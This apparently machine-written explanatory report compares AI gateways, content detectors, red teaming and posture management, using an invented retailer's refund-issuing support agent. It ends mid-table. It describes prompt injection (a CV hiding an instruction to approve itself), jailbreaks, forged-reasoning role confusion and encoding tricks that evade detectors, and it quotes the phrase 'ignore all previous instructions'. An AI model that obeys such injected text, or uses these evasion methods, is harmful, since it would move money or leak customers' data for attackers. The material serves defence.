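# AI gateways and the security tools around them: runtime controls, attack testing and posture management

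## Deployed AI systems, their attackers and the four kinds of security tool

An AI gateway is a server that sits between a company's applications and the AI models or tools those applications use. It handles access, routing, spending limits, logging and basic checks. Companies often combine it with three other kinds of security tool. Runtime controls observe, change or block what an AI system does while it is in use. Offensive testing, also called AI red teaming, means attacking one's own AI system, by hand or automatically, to find weaknesses. AI security posture management (AI-SPM) continuously finds a company's AI models, agents and data stores, and checks their configuration, permissions and data exposure.

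Much of the current demand for AI security tools comes from the spread of agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over several steps and can call tools. An agent that goes wrong can produce bad text, as a chatbot can, but it can also send that text to a customer, change a record or pay someone. On 20 November 2026, the Agent Security Index, an online directory, listed 102 products for securing agents, 42 of them open source.

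### The parts of a deployed system

Such a system is built around a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text one fragment at a time. A company's engineers write an application around the model that supplies everything else. The system prompt is a standing set of instructions that the application places before each conversation. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search function fetches passages from company documents for the model to use. Tools are functions that the application can run for the model, such as a database query, and a tool call is the model's structured request to run one. Many applications reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to external tools and data. Credentials, mostly secret keys, prove to each outside service that the application may use it. Logs record what went into the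 model, what came out and which tools ran.

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom point out that each of these components gives attackers another target.

Take an invented retailer of household appliances. Its support assistant handles about 2,000 customer emails a day, and the support staff can also give it instructions through an internal chat window. The assistant has access to the following:

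- The support mailbox. It reads every incoming message and can send replies to any address. The mailbox connection also lets it delete messages, which it never needs to do.
- Company documents. It searches a shared drive that holds the returns policy and the product manuals, along with supplier contracts and internal notes that no customer should see.
- Customer records. It can look up the name, address and order history of any customer, whoever wrote the email.
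- Refunds. It can call the payment provider's refund function. The system prompt sets a limit of $200 without a manager's approval, but the key for the payment provider carries no limit.
- Logs. The application keeps every prompt, answer and tool call for 90 days, so the logs fill up with customers' personal details.

Suppose a customer writes that her kettle arrived broken. The application joins the system prompt, her email and a description of the available tools into one text and sends it to the model. The model returns a tool call for her order record. The application runs the query with its own database key, appends the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. In later rounds the model requests the returns policy, then a refund of $45, then a reply to the customer. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides this kind of loop into eight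 stages, some of which simple agents skip: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection.

Most attacks in the literature that Shahriar and colleagues surveyed target reasoning and action selection, and the kettle refund shows why. The model produces text without ever touching the payment key, and the application moves the money because that text contains a refund request. Anyone who can steer the text can therefore use the key without stealing it.

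### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides an instruction in their CV for the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. The model treats this text as an instruction, although the recruiter supplied the CV as data.

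SQL injection, a flaw that was once widespread in databases, looks the same. An attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the customer's entry separately, so that the database can never run the entry as a command. An LLM has no such separation to enforce. It receives the retailer's refund limit and a stranger's email as part of one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and computes a likely next token from everything that came before.

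Model developers try to mark the difference with role tags, which label each stretch of text as coming from the system prompt, the user, the model itself or a tool. They train models to give the system prompt the most authority and to use tool output only as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well a model's internal activity reflects these labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags, then trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Since the wording was the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag itself. They then applied it to a conversation in which every word was tagged as user text. For passages in the style of the model's own reasoning, the classifier assigned an average probability of 85% to the reasoning tag and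 only 2% to the user tag.

That conversation ran on one small model, gpt-oss-20b, and a classifier's reading of internal activity is indirect evidence. Two further results strengthen it. When Ye and colleagues reworded forged reasoning to keep its argument but remove the model's characteristic style, the success rate of their attacks fell from 61% to 10%. And across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak secrets, the attack worked 2% of the time when the classifier measured the least confusion about the speaker and 70% when it measured the most. Style, which any attacker can imitate, seems to influence models more than the tag does.

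David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be, and calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. The article cites a simple design rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing information from a party should have its privileges reduced to those of that party. This would severely limit the retailer's assistant, because issuing refunds is a large part of its purpose. A stranger cannot issue refunds, so the assistant could not issue them either while reading a stranger's email.

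### What attackers can do with the support assistant

Security researchers classify attackers by their access to a system. With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and observe the results. With grey-box access, they also know some internal details, such as the system prompt. With white-box access, they have the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Shahriar and colleagues found that most published attacks on agents succeed with black-box access. An attacker can also reach an agent without any access to the model, by publishing a page that the agent will retrieve, by taking control of a tool that it calls or, in the retailer's case, by sending an email, which anyone with an email account can do.

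Prompt injection is direct when the attacker addresses the model as its user. At the retailer, the attacker would be a dishonest employee, or someone with an employee's stolen password, typing into the chat window. The six agencies give an example in which an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch on all machines and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

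Indirect prompt injection arrives in content that the model reads while working, such as the CV, a customer's email, an attachment or a supplier's product manual. Instructions hidden in an email might request a refund on somebody else's order or the home address of a named customer, and a member of staff who opened the same email might not notice them.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, or OWASP (2026), a non-profit known for its rankings of software risks, again put prompt injection first in its 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP acknowledges prompt injection would not make the ten if risks were ranked by raw incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but incidents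 would also be few if attackers had easier ways in, and the incident count alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making drugs. Jailbreaks overlap with prompt injection, since some work by imitating a more authoritative role, but the harm from a jailbreak usually lies in the text itself. A customer who jailbroke the support assistant could get it to write abuse or dangerous advice under the retailer's name, then share the text, even if the attack involved no refund or customer record.

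Data leakage, which OWASP calls sensitive information disclosure and ranks second, can happen without an attacker. The assistant might quote a supplier contract to a customer because the search function returned that passage, or confuse two customers with the same surname. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the practitioners' view of this risk closely matches the record of incidents. The six agencies observe that agents also attract attackers because they gather users' prompts, company documents and the keys to other services in one place.

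Excessive permissions make small mistakes more damaging. OWASP calls this problem excessive agency and traces it to too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. The retailer's assistant has all three: a mailbox connection that can delete messages, a payment key without a limit, and refunds of up to $200 that no person reviews. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 list. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security tools for agents, said in OWASP's announcement that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the retailer should not have let its assistant issue refunds or access customer records.

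Some attackers will ignore the model and target exposed infrastructure, meaning servers, databases or keys that outsiders can reach. If the engineers leave the index of company documents open to the internet without a password, a thief can copy it without writing a prompt. An attacker with a stolen key acts under a trusted identity, so the logs look normal. This risk is greater when companies leave keys unchanged for long periods or share them between several agents. A stolen model key also lets strangers run their own work at the retailer's expense.

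The last of the main threats is compromised software, which the agencies illustrate with a hypothetical company much like the retailer. The company's agent sorts support tickets and looks up account details. Staff add a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps using the old approvals, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The attack doesn't depend on crafted wording, so a filter that reads customer emails would miss it. The agencies also describe an easier method, in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a name close to that of a legitimate one and waits for someone to connect it.

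### The four kinds of tool

Each kind of tool works from different information, which largely determines the threats it can help with. Content detectors and action controls are both runtime controls, but they need to be compared separately. A content detector is a rule or model that labels prompts, retrieved text or answers as acceptable or not; suppliers often sell it as a guardrail or an AI firewall. An action control is a check outside the model that allows or refuses a tool call according to a written policy.

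| Kind of tool | What it sees | When it acts | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gateway | Requests and answers that pass through it, with their sender and cost | On each request | Which model or tool a request reaches, whether it goes through, how much a team can spend |
| Runtime controls | Content detector: the text of prompts, documents and answers. Action control: the proposed tool call and its details | During use, ideally before the text or tool call takes effect | Can block or edit a text; can refuse a tool call or hold it for approval |
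| Offensive testing | How the system responds to attacks | Before release and again after changes | Nothing directly; engineers repair the weaknesses it finds |
| AI-SPM | Models, agents, keys, permissions, settings and data stores | Continuously, independent of any single request | Usually nothing directly; staff correct the faults it reports |

Suppose an email to the retailer contains a hidden demand for a $900 refund. A content detector might identify the demand as an attack before the model reads it. An action control with a $200 limit would block the refund, however innocent the email looked. Testers could have tried the same trick before launch and reported that it worked. An AI-SPM tool could have flagged the payment key months earlier, along with the supplier contracts on the shared drive. The gateway would log the exchange with the model, but the log would include the refund only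 if the engineers had also routed tool calls through the gateway.

Suppliers use these names inconsistently. In *AI Control Platform vs. AI Firewall vs. AI Gateway*, an article republished by the security company Wallarm, Erlin complains that sellers apply the three labels in the title almost at random, and concedes that a firewall can be one feature of a gateway. Erlin recommends judging a tool by what it analyzes and when it acts, rather than by its name. The advice is good, but Wallarm has a commercial interest in the comparison. It sells a control platform, and Erlin says control platforms cover nearly everything that firewalls and gateways miss.

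Directories also have trouble separating these categories. The Agent Security Index describes Fortinet's FortiAIGate as a security gateway but files it under firewalls and guardrails, and it puts runtime security and posture management in a single category of 23 products. OWASP's *AI Security Landscape*, a catalogue of commercial and open-source products, lists NeuralTrust's "Generative Application Firewall" under two stages of a system's life. One entry describes guardrails and the monitoring of agents in operation, and the other describes continuous vulnerability scanning during development. A company that compares products by label alone can easily pay twice for one function and go without another.

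Better labels would still leave some disagreements. One is about where to enforce the rules. A gateway gives a company one place to set policy, but traffic that takes another route escapes it, which is the argument for placing controls inside each application or on employees' computers. Another is whether to focus on text or on actions. David C would put more weight on fixed limits to what the system can do than on keeping malicious text away from the model, while the makers of content detectors sell tools to catch that text early. A third is whether to spend first on blocking attacks, testing for them or putting the configuration in order. The six agencies recommend combining injection filters, red teaming, tight permissions and monitoring, which is reasonable advice but of little help to a company that can afford only one of them this year.

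## The case for one gateway in front of every model

The argument for buying the gateway first is that it sits on the route between applications and model suppliers, so it can apply the same rules to every request, whichever team wrote the application. Gartner Peer Insights' *AI Gateways Reviews and Ratings* describes the gateway as "a central point to enable security, governance and observability".

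Gartner treats AI gateways as a product category, though its boundaries are as loose as those in other directories. Its review site lists 25 products, including F5 AI Guardrails, which mainly monitors and filters text. According to IBM's *Gartner® Market Guide for AI Gateways*, Gartner's October 2025 market guide divides suppliers into API management firms that have added AI features, AI platforms that include a gateway, and makers of purpose-built open-source or partly open products. API management firms already sold gateways for ordinary traffic between programs, so AI traffic was an obvious extension.

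These suppliers often quote Gartner's figures. TrueFoundry's *Gartner® Market Guide for AI Gateways 2025* (2026) cites a forecast that 70% of software teams building on several models will use a gateway by 2028, up from 25% in 2025. Kong, an API management firm, cites a survey from a May 2026 Gartner report, in which 15% of software engineering leaders had deployed a gateway, 31% were rolling one out and 22% were evaluating one. Both companies sell gateways, and the figures measure demand for gateways rather than whether they stop attacks.

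Platform engineers, who build shared infrastructure for a company's other developers, make a more practical case. *AI Gateway for Platform Engineering Teams* (Lin, 2026), an article for the gateway supplier API7, describes a company where one product team calls OpenAI, another tries Anthropic and a third uses Amazon's Bedrock service. Within weeks the company has many supplier keys, and nobody is clearly in charge of policy. In a talk on InfoQ, the builders of a free, open-source gateway, who have less to sell, argued that every organisation should have a gateway, even at small scale, because they kept seeing the same disorder.

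### The path of one model request

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that companies run on their own servers. LiteLLM accepts requests in the format that OpenAI uses, so the retailer's engineers could connect the support assistant by changing an address and a key. When the email about the broken kettle arrives, the request then takes this path:

1. The assistant sends the system prompt, the email and the tool descriptions to the gateway, together with a virtual key. The gateway issued this key itself, and no model supplier would accept it.
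2. The gateway looks up the key. As LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* sets out, a key can carry a list of permitted models, a budget, a rate limit and an expiry date. If the assistant has spent its budget, the request stops here.
3. The gateway runs its input checks. In LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail*, a check receives the text, images and tool definitions from the request, and can let them through, mask part of them or block the call. One check might replace a card number in the email with asterisks.
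4. The gateway chooses a model. The assistant asks for a model by name, and the gateway's settings determine which model that name stands for. If one deployment has a problem, the gateway can send the request to another.
5. The gateway attaches the real supplier key and forwards the request.
6. When the answer comes back, the gateway screens it, including any tool calls in it. LiteLLM's *Tool Permission Guardrail* allows or refuses these by tool name.
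7. The gateway logs the cost, duration, team, key and model, and passes the answer to the assistant.

The kettle refund takes four such trips, one for each of the model's requests.

Virtual keys also need limits on their lifetime and permissions. A company that wants every key to expire within seven days can write that rule as a short program in LiteLLM. But one of the hooks that can run the program does so only when someone creates a key, so a user can create a compliant key and then remove the expiry date. LiteLLM recommends a newer hook that covers creation, editing and renewal. A key that belongs to a gateway administrator can manage other keys, users and teams unless someone restricts it, which is far more access than a support assistant needs.

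### The path of one tool call

In the third round, the model requests the $45 refund, and by default the application would contact the payment provider directly. An MCP gateway sits on this second route, between the application and the provider. *API Gateways, AI Gateways, and MCP Gateways* (Baberwal, 2026) distinguishes AI gateways, which control calls to models, from MCP gateways, which control how agents find and use tools. Many products now do both. Kong reports that Gartner lists MCP support as a mandatory feature of an AI gateway.

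A gateway can restrict tools before the model calls any of them. In API7's *Control Tool Access*, when an application requests a list of tools, the gateway collects them from every connected server and removes those the application's key may not use. The retailer could give its assistant the mailbox functions for reading and sending but not the one for deleting, so the model would never see a delete function. If an attacker's email still led the model to request one, the gateway would check the permission again, refuse the call and return an error that doesn't reveal whether the tool exists.

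The refund is on the permitted list, so the gateway lets the call proceed. It can check the details of the call, and then it adds the credential for the payment server. LiteLLM's *Gateway Auth Reference* lists several methods. The simplest is a fixed key that the gateway stores. Another exchanges the caller's login token for a limited one that acts on that person's behalf. The exchange would suit staff who use the chat window, since the assistant would act with each employee's rights. A customer who emails has no login token to exchange, so those refunds would still use the retailer's own key. The gateway then forwards the call, screens the result and logs both.

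LiteLLM can also sign each tool call with a short-lived token. If the payment server requires that signature, it will reject calls from any application that bypasses the gateway.

Default access to tools differs sharply between gateways. An API7 key cannot use any tools until someone grants it access. LiteLLM's *MCP Deployment Guide* warns that, by default, every authenticated caller can call every MCP tool. Both suppliers offer permissions for individual tools, so a comparison of feature lists would not reveal this difference.

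### The benefits of central control

The clearest gain is that only the gateway holds supplier keys. Without one, ten applications that each use three suppliers might hold thirty keys, in configuration files and on developers' laptops. The gateway needs as few as three. A thief who steals the assistant's virtual key can use only the models on its list, up to its budget, until it expires or someone blocks it. But the gateway becomes a more attractive target.

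An administrator can also block a key quickly by sending one command with its name, and other applications keep working. If several applications shared a supplier key, engineers would have to replace it in all of them at once.

Security teams care most about central policy. tianpan.co's *The Internal LLM Gateway Is the New Service Mesh* (2026) uses redaction, the removal of personal data before a request leaves the company, as its example. A redaction library that a platform team sends to fifty other teams is "a soft suggestion", because each team can forget it, misconfigure it or run an old version. Redaction at the gateway happens even if the application's developers forget it. The article also argues for keeping the record of every external call in one store, under one retention rule. After an incident at the retailer, an investigator could search that store for every request the support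 assistant made on a given afternoon.

However, a single gateway does not guarantee a single policy. API7's *Guardrail Behavior* documents several gaps in the company's own product, AISIX. Checks attached to a model never inspect tool calls. Requests sent to a load-balancing group skip any checks attached to the individual models in it. AISIX does not screen uploaded files, and its log does not flag the omission. API7 deserves credit for publishing these details, and buyers should ask other suppliers for the same list. The policy also does not cover traffic that never reaches a gateway, such as an employee's use of a public chatbot.

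Switching between suppliers is the benefit with the best first-hand account. Atlassian, a software company, built a gateway that gives over 40 of its own development teams access to more than 20 models. When one supplier has an outage, the gateway falls back to another model or supplier, and Atlassian says this has contained several incidents. It also reports significant improvements in uptime but gives no figures. Atlassian does not discuss the extra security testing that fallback requires. The backup model may respond differently to a malicious email, so the retailer would need to test it as well as the usual one.

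### A server or a library

A company can get some of these functions without a separate gateway server, which adds delay and can fail. LiteLLM also offers a library that runs inside the application, and recommends it for a single Python application that needs no virtual keys, central logs or checks. Langfuse's *What is an AI gateway?* gives similar advice for one team with one supplier and moderate traffic. This advice runs against Langfuse's interest, since it has its own gateway in public testing.

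With a library, though, the supplier key stays in the application, and its developers can change the rules. The retailer's assistant can look up customers and pay refunds, so a gateway that the assistant's developers cannot switch off is worth the extra server. A library might be enough if the assistant only answered questions about kettles.

There is less agreement on how many gateways to run. LiteLLM recommends one for models and tools together, but it also describes splitting them, so that an attacker who breaks into an internet-facing MCP gateway does not get the model keys. Baberwal worries that companies will buy a separate system for each kind of traffic and repeat the fragmentation of their API gateways. TrueFoundry's *Gartner on AI Gateways* (2026) cites a forecast that 40% of enterprises will have two or more AI gateways by 2027. If that is right, many companies that bought a gateway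 to keep their policies consistent will have to keep them consistent between gateways.

### Streamed answers and the delay from checks

Chat applications usually stream an answer, showing the words as the model produces them. That conflicts with screening, because a check on the complete answer can't start until the model has finished, and by then the user has read most of it. In LiteLLM, a custom check on a streamed answer normally runs after delivery, so it can record a violation but not prevent it. Some of LiteLLM's built-in checks instead hold back the whole answer until it passes.

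API7 holds back a streamed answer whenever a blocking check applies to it. Depending on the check, it holds the full answer or releases it in sections. By default it holds up to 256 kilobytes and blocks anything longer. It does not scan the reasoning that a model generates before its answer, even when it fully checks the answer.

The retailer's customers receive finished emails, so they won't notice if answers are held for checking. Staff using the chat window would notice a pause, but the assistant can show them customers' addresses and order histories, and a check that runs after delivery cannot undo the disclosure.

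Checks add delay even without streaming. Suppose three input checks take 40, 90 and 150 milliseconds, the model takes 1,200 and an output check takes 120. The gateway can run the input checks before it calls the model, either one after another or all at once. It can also run them during the model call and hold the answer until they finish.

| Input checks | Delay added to one model call | Delay added to the kettle refund (four calls) |
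|---|---|---|
| One after another | 40 + 90 + 150 + 120 = 400 ms | 1.6 seconds |
| Together, before the model call | 150 + 120 = 270 ms | 1.1 seconds |
| Alongside the model call | 120 ms | 0.5 seconds |

Running checks at the same time as the model gives up some protection. LiteLLM warns that a check run this way can block a request but cannot reliably mask anything in it, because the request may leave before the edit is ready. A blocked email containing a card number may therefore already have reached the model supplier. Redaction has to finish before the request is sent, so the customer has to wait for it. A check for malicious instructions can run alongside the model, provided the gateway holds the answer, and any tool calls in it, until the check has finished.

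Averages also hide the slow cases. If each check independently has a 1% chance of being unusually slow, there is about a 15% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁶) that at least one of the sixteen checks in the kettle refund will be. Running the checks in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't change that probability. tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026) says companies often give the checking service a fraction of the main model's capacity, so it is the first part to become overloaded when traffic rises. It recommends running load tests with the checks switched on.

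### When a check does not answer

A checking service can crash, run out of quota or take too long. The gateway then either lets the request pass unchecked, which engineers call failing open, or stops it, which they call failing closed. According to tianpan.co, companies often make this choice by accident. They might, for example, accept a product's default settings. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* page covers a checking service from Palo Alto Networks, for which the gateway by default waits 10 seconds and then blocks the request. For the service in LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, it waits 30 seconds by default and then lets the request through. A company that replaced one service with the other could reverse its policy without noticing.

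Software updates can also change which requests a gateway lets through. API7 used to let through requests it could not read by default, but version 0.11.0 changed the default to blocking them. Older versions also ignored this setting for simple keyword filters and filters for personal data. If someone had set one of those filters to fail open, the setting takes effect after the upgrade and the filter starts letting unreadable requests through.

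The retailer should fail closed on customer emails. At 2,000 emails a day, a one-hour outage would slightly delay about 80 replies. Failing open would expose the refund function during that hour. It would also give attackers a reason to cause the outage, perhaps by flooding the mailbox with long messages until the checks time out, then sending the email with the hidden instructions. For a tool that only suggests product descriptions to the marketing team, failing open is reasonable as long as somebody monitors how often it happens. API7 records most of these bypasses with a reason, so staff can set an alert on them.

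### What a single request leaves out

Even if every check is fast and accurate and the gateway never fails, the checks rely on the requests that applications send, and those requests omit much of what matters about a refund.

One gap is that a gateway cannot trace retrieved text to its source. Langfuse points out that gateway logs stop at the request and cannot show the chain of agent steps and retrieved passages behind it. When the assistant retrieves a passage from the shared drive, the gateway receives only the finished prompt. A check can use the role tags to distinguish the system prompt from a user's message, but it cannot determine whether a paragraph about returns came from the retailer's own policy or from a supplier's manual that a stranger had altered. The engineers could have the assistant label each passage with its source, but the check would then depend on the assistant labeling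 correctly.

The gateway also can't tell customers apart by virtual key, because every customer's email arrives under the support assistant's key. In LiteLLM, the application can name the end user in a separate field. An optional setting replaces the user name sent to the model supplier with a fingerprint of the virtual key. This stops an application from disguising which key it used, but doesn't identify who wrote the email.

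The retailer's own rules are also hard to enforce at the gateway. LiteLLM can restrict which parameters a tool call may contain, but restricting their names doesn't limit the refund amount. A custom check could refuse any refund above $200, but it would still pass five $190 refunds on the same order unless it kept a running total, and it would pass a $45 refund on someone else's order. To catch these, the check would need the order database, the refund history and a reliable link between the email's sender and the customer account. The retailer would then have rebuilt much of its refund system inside the gateway, even though the refund system already has the records it needs to refuse the payment.

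## The case for screening prompts and answers

A gateway can pass a customer's email to a content detector even though it can't verify that a $45 refund is going to the right customer. The detector doesn't need an order database to detect a sentence telling the assistant to ignore its instructions.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) calls detectors the cheapest defence to deploy, because a company can add one without changing the agent or the model. A detector can also stop an attack before the model reads it, so that nobody has to work out afterwards what the agent did.

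Screening the text is the only obvious way to prevent some harms. If an assistant's email insults a customer or quotes a supplier contract, the tool call that sends it looks like the call for any other reply, so only a check on the wording will stop the email.

Crude attacks are also easy to catch. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that Uber runs in front of its customer-facing agents in *Persona Guardrail*. As a baseline, they gave a language model only a general description of each agent and asked it to sort messages. The model flagged 92.6% of the attacks.

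### How a detector judges a text

The simplest detector is a pattern, a rule that matches fixed wording such as "ignore all previous instructions". Patterns run almost instantly and always give the same result for the same text. Attackers avoid them by rephrasing. Customers also set them off by accident when a harmless message resembles an attack, such as "please ignore my previous email, I found the receipt".

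To train a small classifier, developers collect texts, label each one as harmless or as an attack, and adjust the classifier's weights until its scores match the labels. The classifier then gives each new text a score between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Most of the classifiers that Liu tested have between 68 million and 596 million weights, far fewer than the models they protect.

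A large model can also act as a judge. Engineers write the policy into a prompt, add the text to be checked, and ask for a yes or no. Liu turns the reply into a score by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as its first word. This approach is flexible because a company can change the policy by editing the prompt. Pal and colleagues chose a judge because they found that a trained classifier did well on agents in its training data but worse on new ones.

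Judges are slow if they write out their reasoning first. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports on a judge that writes an argument for a harmless reading of a prompt, then one for a harmful reading, and then compares the two, which took 9.8 seconds per prompt. A second version, trained to do the comparison without writing it out, took 0.5 seconds with about the same accuracy.

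Redaction tools find personal data with similar methods. Pattern matching works well for card numbers, which have a fixed length and a built-in checksum. Names and addresses have no fixed form, so tools such as Microsoft's Presidio add a trained model to find them. If the tool misses an address, the address goes to the model supplier. If it mistakes an order number for a card number and redacts it, the assistant can't find the order. The checksum reduces these false matches, but about one random number in ten passes it.

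### Where the checks go

The retailer could screen text at four points: the customer's email, passages from the shared drive, results from tools, and the finished answer. The first three checks look mainly for injected instructions, while the last looks for abuse, dangerous advice and other people's data. Passages from the shared drive take the least work to screen, because the retailer can check each file once when adding it to the search index and again only if it changes.

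A detector that works at one of these points may fail at another. Liu ran fifteen detectors on the text that tools return in two simulated settings. AgentDojo covers office, travel and banking tasks, and τ-bench covers customer service for a retailer and an airline. To get harmless text, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task without a model. Liu then planted attacks in the data and replayed the calls.

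One detector, PIGuard, gave a banking tool's message "Password updated" the maximum score of 1.00. At its default threshold, it flagged 29.5% of the harmless AgentDojo results. Those false alarms would have stopped 59.8% of tasks, because a task fails if the detector drops any result the task needs.

The training data seems to explain this. PIGuard's developers trained it partly on complete examples from BIPIA, an older test with attacks in emails, tables and code. When Liu set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless texts, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on agent-style inputs, caught 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench.

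This result is encouraging for the retailer because the τ-bench attacks were in product names, which an outside seller could write. But it is a best case, because Liu set each threshold on the same harmless texts used for scoring, and an attacker who adapted to the detector would get more attacks past it.

Some content never reaches a text detector. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), two text-only detectors blocked none of 300 inputs, harmful or harmless, that arrived through a channel they could not read. A detector built for several media could still distinguish the harmful inputs from the harmless ones. Customers who report a broken kettle tend to attach a photograph, so the retailer would also need to check images if its model can read them.

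### Thresholds and long inputs

To set a threshold, engineers score a large sample of their own harmless texts and choose the score that only 1% of the texts exceed. They then measure how many test attacks the detector catches at that threshold. If it catches too few, they can accept more false alarms or try another detector.

Sometimes no threshold catches enough attacks without flagging too many harmless prompts. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three detectors and tested them on harmless prompts about security, which share vocabulary with attacks. They wanted an F1 score of at least 0.95 with no more than 10% of those prompts flagged. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, and reaches 1 only if both are 100%. No threshold met both targets, and even at the most favourable setting, their strongest type of detector flagged 22.6% of the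 harmless prompts on average.

These prompts were deliberately difficult, so the retailer's emails should cause fewer false alarms. Shire and Kim also found that thresholds do not carry over between versions of a detector. They trained the same classifier five times with different random starting points, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A company should therefore reset its threshold after every detector update.

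The sample of harmless texts has to be large. *AgentRedBench* (2026) reports a detector that flagged none of 110 harmless texts, but its actual false positive rate could still be 2.7%. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a company would need to test about 3,000 harmless texts without a false alarm.

Long documents need their own threshold, which engineers should set using whole documents. The detectors in Liu's test accept between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time, so engineers split anything longer into segments and usually flag the whole document if one segment scores too high. A 20,000-token product manual makes 40 segments of 512 tokens. With a 1% false positive rate per segment and independent errors, the chance of a false alarm somewhere in the manual is 33% (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). Segments should also overlap so that a boundary doesn't split an attacker's instruction, and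 the overlap adds more segments.

Uber instead caps the length of prompts its detector accepts. The cap keeps delays predictable but rejects 2.1% of production prompts before the detector runs. At the retailer, 2.1% would be about 42 emails a day, and customers with complicated complaints write the longest emails.

### What current detectors catch and what they block

Uber's choice of model shows what a company gives up for speed and few false alarms. Pal and colleagues compared five models as judges of messages for one production agent, using three sets of harmless requests, one set of off-topic requests and one set of attacks.

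| Model | Harmless requests approved | Off-topic requests wrongly approved | Attacks wrongly approved | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Uber's choice) | 99–100% | 5% | 15% | 95 ms |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96–99% | 1% | 7% | 150 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 85–93% | 0% | 7% | 170 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77–84% | 0.5% | 12% | 168 ms |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49–67% | 5% | 11% | 81 ms |

Uber picked the model that let through the most attacks. That choice is defensible for a service with many honest customers, since Qwen3-8B would have turned away between 7% and 15% of them, but it means Uber needs other controls behind the detector.

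Uber's detector also checks whether a request belongs to the agent's job, using an allowlist, a written list of what customers may ask for. Pal and colleagues tested this on 2,180 labelled messages, most of them synthetic. The judge caught 57.3% of off-topic messages when given only a general description of the agent. With an allowlist that the team had revised once after studying its errors, it caught 93.5% while blocking fewer than 4% of harmless messages. Adding a list of forbidden requests raised the share of harmless messages blocked to 8.2% and lowered overall accuracy.

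The labels in this test came from the same allowlist that the judge applied, so the test cannot reveal a badly written list. If the retailer's allowlist covered deliveries, returns, refunds and product questions, the judge would block a request for supplier contracts but approve a request for a refund on somebody else's order, because refunds are on the list.

Uber reports that in production its detector wrongly blocks less than 1% of messages and wrongly allows less than 2%. The figures are Uber's own, though it does not appear to be selling the system. The second figure is far lower than the 15% in the table, perhaps because real attacks are cruder than test attacks or because the team kept improving the lists. Pal and colleagues did not test indirect injection, so the results apply better to the retailer's chat window than to a manual with hidden instructions.

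In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 18 detectors of harmful content, rather than of injected instructions. They had four small models answer 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, 57% of them unsafe. Two of the models had been modified to stop refusing. Three larger models labelled each prompt, each answer and the reasoning before it, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

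The detectors did best on prompts, with an average F1 of 75.8%, compared with 70.5% on answers and 66.3% on reasoning. Google's ShieldGemma models and Meta's Llama Guard 2 mostly erred by blocking safe content, while Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard mostly erred by letting unsafe content through. PolyGuard-8B was the most balanced on prompts, missing 9.6% of unsafe ones and flagging 9.1% of safe ones.

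Detectors have improved a good deal since Meta released the first Llama Guard in 2023. Meta trained it on 13,997 examples, and it scored 39.9% on the prompts in TRACE. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, a 2026 detector from Alibaba trained on 2.8 million examples, scored 88.3%, though it also started from a much better base model.

Encoded text remains a weakness. Wu and colleagues found that scores on prompts disguised with a simple cipher or with Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters, fell to 48.4% for YuFeng-XGuard-8B and 4.6% for PolyGuard-8B. A company can decode common formats before screening, or refuse encoded text if its customers, like the retailer's, have no reason to send it.

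In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested four products against more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts and 1,000 harmless ones. One was their own, also called GuardrailAgent. It compares each prompt and answer with stored jailbreaks and with summaries of published attack methods. The detection rates below come from attacks on ChatGLM3-6B, an older model they chose for its weak built-in protection.

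| Product | Jailbreaks detected | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GuardrailAgent | 93.9% | 1.6% |
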